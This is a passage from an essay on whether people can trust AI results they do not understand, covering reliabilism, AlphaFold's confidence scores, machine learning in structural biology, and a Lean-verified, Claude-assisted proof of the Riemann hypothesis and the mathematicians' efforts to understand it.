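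The philosopher Paul Humphreys makes the main criticism, that a few terrible errors can destroy trust in a program even if they barely change its success rate. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) describes a hypothetical face-recognition program that nearly always identifies the right suspect, then names an innocent person. Humphreys holds that one such mistake can be reason enough to stop calling the program reliable.

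Durán replies that errors like this happen when one of the grounds for trust was faulty or missing, so people can set conditions for suspending or revising their trust. He cites the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused software from Ariane 4 without properly checking it against the new rocket's flight path, and a number for horizontal velocity grew too large for the space the program had reserved for it. A formal check of the software would have caught this. The example suits ordinary software better than neural networks, because investigators could trace the failure to one conversion between number formats, and Pearl says nobody can do that with deep learning.

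Other critics raise different objections. If a doctor and a program disagree about a treatment, reliabilism implies that the doctor should follow whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that hospitals already use such programs without knowing whether the doctor or the program is more reliable. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, doubts that people can establish a tool's reliability while ignoring its internal features. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that even a reliable model may not give its users knowledge. Someone who believes, purely from the odds, that a lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right but does not know that it has lost. Philosophers care about that distinction, but a patient would usually accept a result that is almost certainly right.

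### Dyson's third law

A record of good results may also be all that people can get. George Dyson's third law is that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently "will be too complicated to understand". If he is right, people could never have had the understanding that Ramakrishnan regrets losing.

Dyson gives no argument for the law. In the text on Epstein Exposed, he states it after two older laws, neither of which implies it. One is Ashby's Law, that an effective control system must be as complex as whatever it controls. If understanding were like control, a brain could not understand anything more complex than itself. But the computer scientist Danny Hillis explains in the same book that a controller only has to track the states that matter for its goals. A thermostat, for example, can control a room's temperature without tracking every molecule of air.

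The other law, which Dyson attributes to John von Neumann, is that the simplest complete model of an organism is the organism itself. That law rules out a short description that includes everything, but explanations always leave things out. A physicist can explain why heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside without describing the path of any molecule.

Ramakrishnan's essay also contains an apparent counterexample to the law. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, and its programmers could say what each part of the program was for. A defender of the law might reply that Deep Blue was not really intelligent. But if the reason is that people understood it, the law is true by definition and no system could count as a counterexample.

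So the third law is an assertion, though it may be a fair guess about very large networks. Dyson bleakly concludes from it that people's relationship with true AI will be "a matter of faith, not proof". A reliabilist would answer that testing the system and keeping a record is a third option.

### What AlphaFold can and cannot tell biologists

The best evidence for the reliabilist comes from Ramakrishnan's own field. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Hassabis and Manyika put the number of shapes an average protein could take at about 10³⁰⁰, far too many to try one by one. Finding the right one by experiment can take years, but DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades, and DeepMind has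 since used it to predict some 200 million more.

Biologists had a good way to check AlphaFold 2's predictions. They hold a regular competition in which teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) describes hundreds of scientists gathering online for the 2020 conference. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where 100 means that every amino acid is in the right place. The organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable with experimental results. On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 2's median was 87.

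Ramakrishnan, then in his last month as president of the Royal Society, contributed a comment to DeepMind's announcement of 30 November 2020. He called the work a stunning advance that had come decades before many in the field would have predicted, and he looked forward to seeing it change biological research. This was his first public response to a great success for opaque AI in his own subject, and it was enthusiastic and did not mention any loss of understanding. But a few words of congratulation in a company's announcement hardly show that he had changed his mind, and in his introduction for Edge he had asked for regular critical assessments of AI by technical experts and broader thinkers.

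AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, estimating how well that part of the prediction would match an experiment. DeepMind advises users to treat regions scoring above 90 as highly accurate and to be wary of those below 70. Scores under 50 often mark stretches of the chain that have no fixed shape. A biologist can therefore rely on one part of a prediction and ignore another without knowing how the network produced either.

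AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the protein folds. A real chain reaches its shape through a series of movements, often in well under a second, and AlphaFold does not show which parts fold first or what makes a chain go wrong. In terms of Ramakrishnan's car analogy, biologists have learned what the engine looks like but still have to work out how it runs. Hassabis himself describes AlphaFold 2's output as a static snapshot of something that moves. AlphaFold 3 adds predictions of how pairs of molecules fit together, but these are also structures rather than explanations.

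Daniela Rhodes, an emeritus scientist at Ramakrishnan's institute, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, told People's Daily Online, "It's a really good prediction, but it's still a prediction."

### How a good record can mislead

Suppose a program predicts protein shapes, is right 92% of the time, and marks each answer as high or low confidence. These confidence scores are useful because biologists can accept the high-confidence answers and test the others in the laboratory. But the scores can fail if biologists later use the program on proteins unlike those in its training data.

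| Invented results per 1,000 proteins | Familiar kind | New kind |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence answers | 800 | 700 |
| Correct among these | 784 (98%) | 420 (60%) |
| Low-confidence answers | 200 | 300 |
| Correct among these | 136 (68%) | 180 (60%) |
| Correct overall | 920 (92%) | 600 (60%) |

The arrangement works very well with familiar proteins. Of the program's 80 mistakes, 64 are among the answers that go to the laboratory, and only 2% of the answers that biologists accept are wrong. With the new kind of protein, 40% of the accepted answers are wrong, and answers given with high confidence are no more likely to be right than the others.

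The overall record would barely show this. If 500 proteins out of 10,000 are of the new kind, the program is still right 90.4% of the time. Biologists accept 292 wrong answers, and almost half of them (140) come from the 5% of proteins that are of the new kind.

A few experiments would expose the problem. If biologists tested ten high-confidence answers for the new kind of protein, the chance that all ten were right would be about 0.6%. But they wouldn't think to test these proteins separately unless they already suspected a difference.

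Real systems have failed in this way. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman, 2023) describes a vision model that Alcorn and colleagues tested in 2019. It recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97% of possible poses wrong. It labelled a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute, with high confidence. Newer models may well do better on scooters, but people have tested every model on only a limited range of cases.

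Buijsman proposes measuring a network's reliability over cases similar to the one at hand. He concludes that measuring it over every possible input makes no sense, since almost any network would fail. But it is hard to know which cases count as similar. A network that responds to the label in the corner of a chest X-ray, as in the pneumonia study, may treat two X-rays quite differently even though they look alike to a doctor. People need some idea of what the network responds to in order to choose the right comparison, so a reliabilist has a practical reason to want at least a little understanding.

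### Neural networks in the microscope

Ramakrishnan's contrast between neural networks and his own laboratory's data analysis was already weakening when the book came out. Before software can combine an electron microscope's pictures, someone has to find the copies of the molecule, called particles, in them. People's Daily Online reports that Rhodes has used machine learning in her laboratory since 2018, and that researchers can now use computers to identify millions of particles instead of picking them out by hand.

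Neural networks are now also used at a later stage. Experts used to spend weeks or more fitting a protein's atoms into the three-dimensional map that software makes from the pictures. Sjors Scheres's group, also at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, developed ModelAngelo, a neural network that does this automatically. The group reported in 2024 that ModelAngelo's protein models were similar in quality to those built by human experts. The network can also help identify proteins that researchers did not know were in the map.

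So the essay's statement that "we designed the algorithms" no longer covers every step between the microscope and the finished structure. Scientists understand their tools less well than they used to, but they can still check whether ModelAngelo's atoms fit the map and whether the distances between bonded atoms match known chemistry. An expert who distrusts part of the atomic model can rebuild that part by hand.

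## Can people come to understand the results afterwards?

Scientists who rely on a result they do not understand may come to understand it later. If they usually do, the loss of understanding that disturbs Ramakrishnan is only temporary. The best test so far is a proof that closely resembles the one he imagined in 2019.

### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, whose only factors are one and themselves. The mathematician Kit Yates explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before, but mathematicians can predict how common primes are on average.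 According to the hypothesis, the true count is never too far from that prediction.

For example, the standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, which is 130 more than the actual 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to *x* is always less than (√*x* × ln *x*) ÷ (8π), once *x* is at least 2,657. For one million, this limit is about 550. A computer can easily count the primes below a million, but counting can't establish the limit for every *x*. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, gives this version, in which all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is ½.

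Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean and a four-page note, but no readable paper. He had also generated a version in ordinary mathematical prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½. He didn't publish this version because he thought it would be inappropriate to release something so unreadable.

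### What Lean checks and what people must check

Lean's small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms of mathematics or from earlier steps, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means.

Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines a prime as any whole number above 1. The proof then takes one line, because every even number above 2 is 2 plus a whole number above 1. Lean would accept the proof as valid, but it proves only a trivial fact.

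People therefore had to confirm that the Riemann hypothesis was stated correctly, that the code compiled, that it proved that exact statement, and that the checking programs were sound. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof had passed all four checks. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false result, provided that set theory is sound.

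In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Michael Rubinstein reports checking the proof himself at the University of Waterloo. He compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on and found no errors.

A blog post, Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), mentions critics who found that some intermediate definitions in the proof were vacuous. That could not make the theorem false, because the final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and the kernel accepts it only if it follows from the axioms. The vacuous definitions could still confuse someone trying to learn from the code.

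This is much better evidence than the record of past successes a reliabilist would cite, because the checks covered this particular proof from beginning to end.

### How close this comes to the forecast

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a remark in The Register by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Mathematicians are as sure of this theorem as of almost anything in their subject, but they cannot yet explain it. Such a wide gap between verification and understanding is rare.

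Even so, the case matches only part of Ramakrishnan's forecast. He imagined a theorem whose proof, or even whose statement, no human *can* understand. Mathematicians have understood this statement since 1859. Nobody has read the whole proof in the two weeks since its release, but that does not show that nobody ever will understand it. Buzzard limited his own remark with the words "at the minute."

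Part of the main idea is already clear in outline. Alpöge says the proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a simpler version of the problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most ten solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, so Claude suggested imitating one with a very long chain of constructions called theta lifts.

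Alpöge warns that he has little mastery of this area of mathematics, and that parts of his account paraphrase a summary by Claude that might make no sense. So the person who knows the proof best understands its strategy but, he says, not all of its details.

Ramakrishnan also doubted that machines could replace human creativity. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence against that view, since the mathematician Terence Tao had said only weeks earlier that the problem needed something beyond current AI. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador is less impressed by the proof's originality. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search because the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics.

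### The first two weeks of explanation

Volunteers began trying to map and shrink the proof almost at once. Jay's *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says they found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including a lot of well-established mathematics that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Much of the proof's length therefore comes from writing out things that mathematicians already know. But 6.6% of 17 million lines is still more than a million, and only one of the original files contained any comments. When the volunteers deleted code that the final theorem did not use, they could remove only about 8%, and their shortened version never compiled.

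Rewriting the proof worked far better. On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released two versions he had made with colleagues and Claude. The compact version has about 76,000 lines, and the readable one has about 300,000, with explanations and guides for human readers. Rubinstein checked the compact version, and by the next day it had passed every test.

Jay estimates that the compact version would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming the same number of lines per page as in Alpöge's unpublished 250,000-page text. The estimate is very rough, because the same assumption gives more than 5,000 pages for the readable version, which contains the same theorems. Either length would be a huge amount to read, but specialists have worked through very long proofs before.

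Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide to the proof, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. He works through the simplest case in full and shows how the Riemann hypothesis would follow from thirteen other statements. The guide is unfinished and does not prove any of the thirteen, though he identifies what it takes from the Lean code. Readers can follow the last part of the argument, but they can't yet learn from the guide why the thirteen statements are true.

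On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Horvitz and West's fear that people will lose interest in understanding does not seem to apply to these mathematicians, at least for a problem this famous.

There may also be a second proof. Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at Stanford, wrote one without AI, and his colleague Ravi Vakil made it known after Alpöge's announcement. Another Stanford mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reviewing the 940-page manuscript for months. Number 10, citing Scientific American, quotes Conrad as saying it is still "undergoing major revision". IANS (2026) reports that several mathematicians found problems in the draft with help from AI models, and that Vakil said Masullo would have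 to resolve them before anyone could accept the proof.

Experts know that Alpöge's proof is correct, though they have not read it. They can read Masullo's argument but do not know whether it is correct. If he can repair it, people might understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true without ever understanding Claude's proof.

### Is a checked proof enough?

Scientific American's *The Scariest Problem in Math* (2026) recounts how a journalist asked mathematicians at a Harvard workshop in October 2024 whether they would mind if AI solved their favourite problem. They said it made no difference to them because they "just wanted to read the proof", taking for granted that there would be one to read.

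The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. They point out that a proof traditionally lets mathematicians believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they can check every step themselves. Ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and philosophers have usually explained their success by saying that someone could in principle turn them into complete formal proofs. On that view, the readable proof is a convenient substitute for the ideal, formal one. De Toffoli and Duede believe the flood of AI-generated formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider this ideal.

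They are right that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. It's less clear that a machine-checked proof forces people to take someone's word for a theorem. According to Jay, anyone with a fairly ordinary computer can build the compact version in one or two hours. They do have to trust the software, but it is probably more reliable than a reader's concentration over a 940-page argument. Even if mathematicians agreed not to call Alpöge's code a proof, they would still know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why.

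For some purposes, knowing that the hypothesis is true is enough. Yates points to hundreds of results that number theorists had proved only by assuming it. All of these are now theorems, and nobody needs to understand Claude's argument to use them. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who did the most to verify the proof, say they have full confidence in it, but they also look forward to work that will explain its new ideas.

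Mathematicians had a similar argument fifty years ago. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and used a computer to check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this had changed what mathematicians meant by a proof, because no person could survey the whole argument. Other mathematicians later cut the number of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof assistant to check the whole proof.

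Over three decades the proof became shorter and more certain, but people still needed a computer to check the cases. This history gives reason to doubt that a readable proof always follows. Mathematicians understood Appel and Haken's strategy from the start, but they lacked a reason that covered all the cases at once. Some theorems may not have a short explanation, whether people or machines prove them.

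### What Tao means by digestion

Three months before Alpöge's announcement, Tao (2026) warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. His account of what would be missing is fuller than Ramakrishnan's.

Tao thinks mathematicians want much more than to solve problems, though they have often described that as their goal. Someone must find a proof, verify it and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to absorb its ideas and use them in their own work. Finally, the result becomes part of the standard theory that students learn, usually after mathematicians have found its most natural form and replaced the first proof with a better one. Tao calls this last stage canonicalization and considers it the most valuable.

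These goals used to go together because a person who solved a hard problem generally had to develop new techniques, which they could teach to others. AI can separate them by producing a correct proof without anyone learning a technique. McBurnett reports that Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting it.

Tao also has a practical reason for this. Many applications of mathematics become feasible only after people fully understand the theory behind them, and AI systems themselves learn from the textbooks and papers in which mathematicians have worked out that understanding. If he is right, even someone who only wants more correct answers has a reason to value understanding.

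He does not think that better AI writing will be enough. In a paper by a human, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark often shows the reader where the author struggled. An AI system may remove these signs, making routine and difficult steps look equally easy. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer recommends a partial remedy, which is for authors who use AI to trace its sources and rewrite the argument in their own words. They are then likely to discover which steps they cannot explain.

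### Learning from what machines have found

There is some evidence that people can learn new ideas from AI results, sometimes quickly. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the largest possible number grew only slightly faster than *n*, and eventually more slowly than *n*<sup>1.01</sup> or any other fixed power above 1.

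Within about a week, mathematicians had reused the proof's core technique. That required understanding it well enough to apply it somewhere new, which is a large part of understanding why a result is true. They did not need to know how the AI system had found it. People can therefore understand a proof by an opaque system, although the mathematicians' quick success with this one is little evidence of how long it will take to understand a proof on the scale of Alpöge's.

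Chess provides a more direct test, because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and produced no explanations. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract ideas from the network and teach them to people. They compared the network's internal activity for lines of play it preferred with its activity for worse alternatives, and treated each pattern that separated the two as a possible concept. They kept only the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that seemed new to human chess.

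Four leading grandmasters each tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

This is encouraging, but four people is a very small sample. If each had been as likely to get worse as to improve, all four would still have improved one time in sixteen. There was also no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task. The researchers scored the players on whether they found AlphaZero's moves, which shows that the players could apply an idea to new cases, but not that they could explain it. Most people have much less expertise than a leading grandmaster, and few subjects have a program that can supply the right answer on demand.

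Scientists can sometimes turn an opaque model into one that people can read. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on thirty years of data about the movements of the Sun, planets and large moons. A second program then searched for a simple formula that matched the forces the network had learned, and found Newton's law of gravitation. A physicist can work out what this formula implies and look for cases where it fails, neither of which is practical with the network's list of weights.

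The researchers had made the task easier by building in two of Newton's laws of motion, and they knew what the right answer looked like. Gravity also follows a very short formula. Biology often doesn't follow short formulas, and a search for one may find nothing accurate enough to use.

### When proofs arrive faster than people can absorb them

Even if mathematicians could eventually understand any given AI result, they might not have time to understand them all. Tao calls this problem "proof indigestion". He expects proofs to go from scarce to abundant, with AI systems producing them faster than people can referee them, let alone work them into standard theory.

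Suppose AI systems produce 100 important theorems a year and mathematicians can digest 40. After ten years, 600 are waiting, and a theorem that joins the back of the queue will wait 15 years. After twenty years, 1,200 are waiting and the delay is 30 years. Mathematicians eventually understand each theorem, but the number that nobody understands keeps growing, so the loss is permanent for mathematics as a whole.

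Mathematicians would start with the most interesting theorems, and one good idea might explain fifty results at once. AI may also help them digest more each year, as it did when Sernau and his colleagues produced a readable version of the Riemann proof within five days. But Tao doubts that authors and their tools can do much to speed up the later stages, because other mathematicians have to absorb a result before it can become part of the standard theory.
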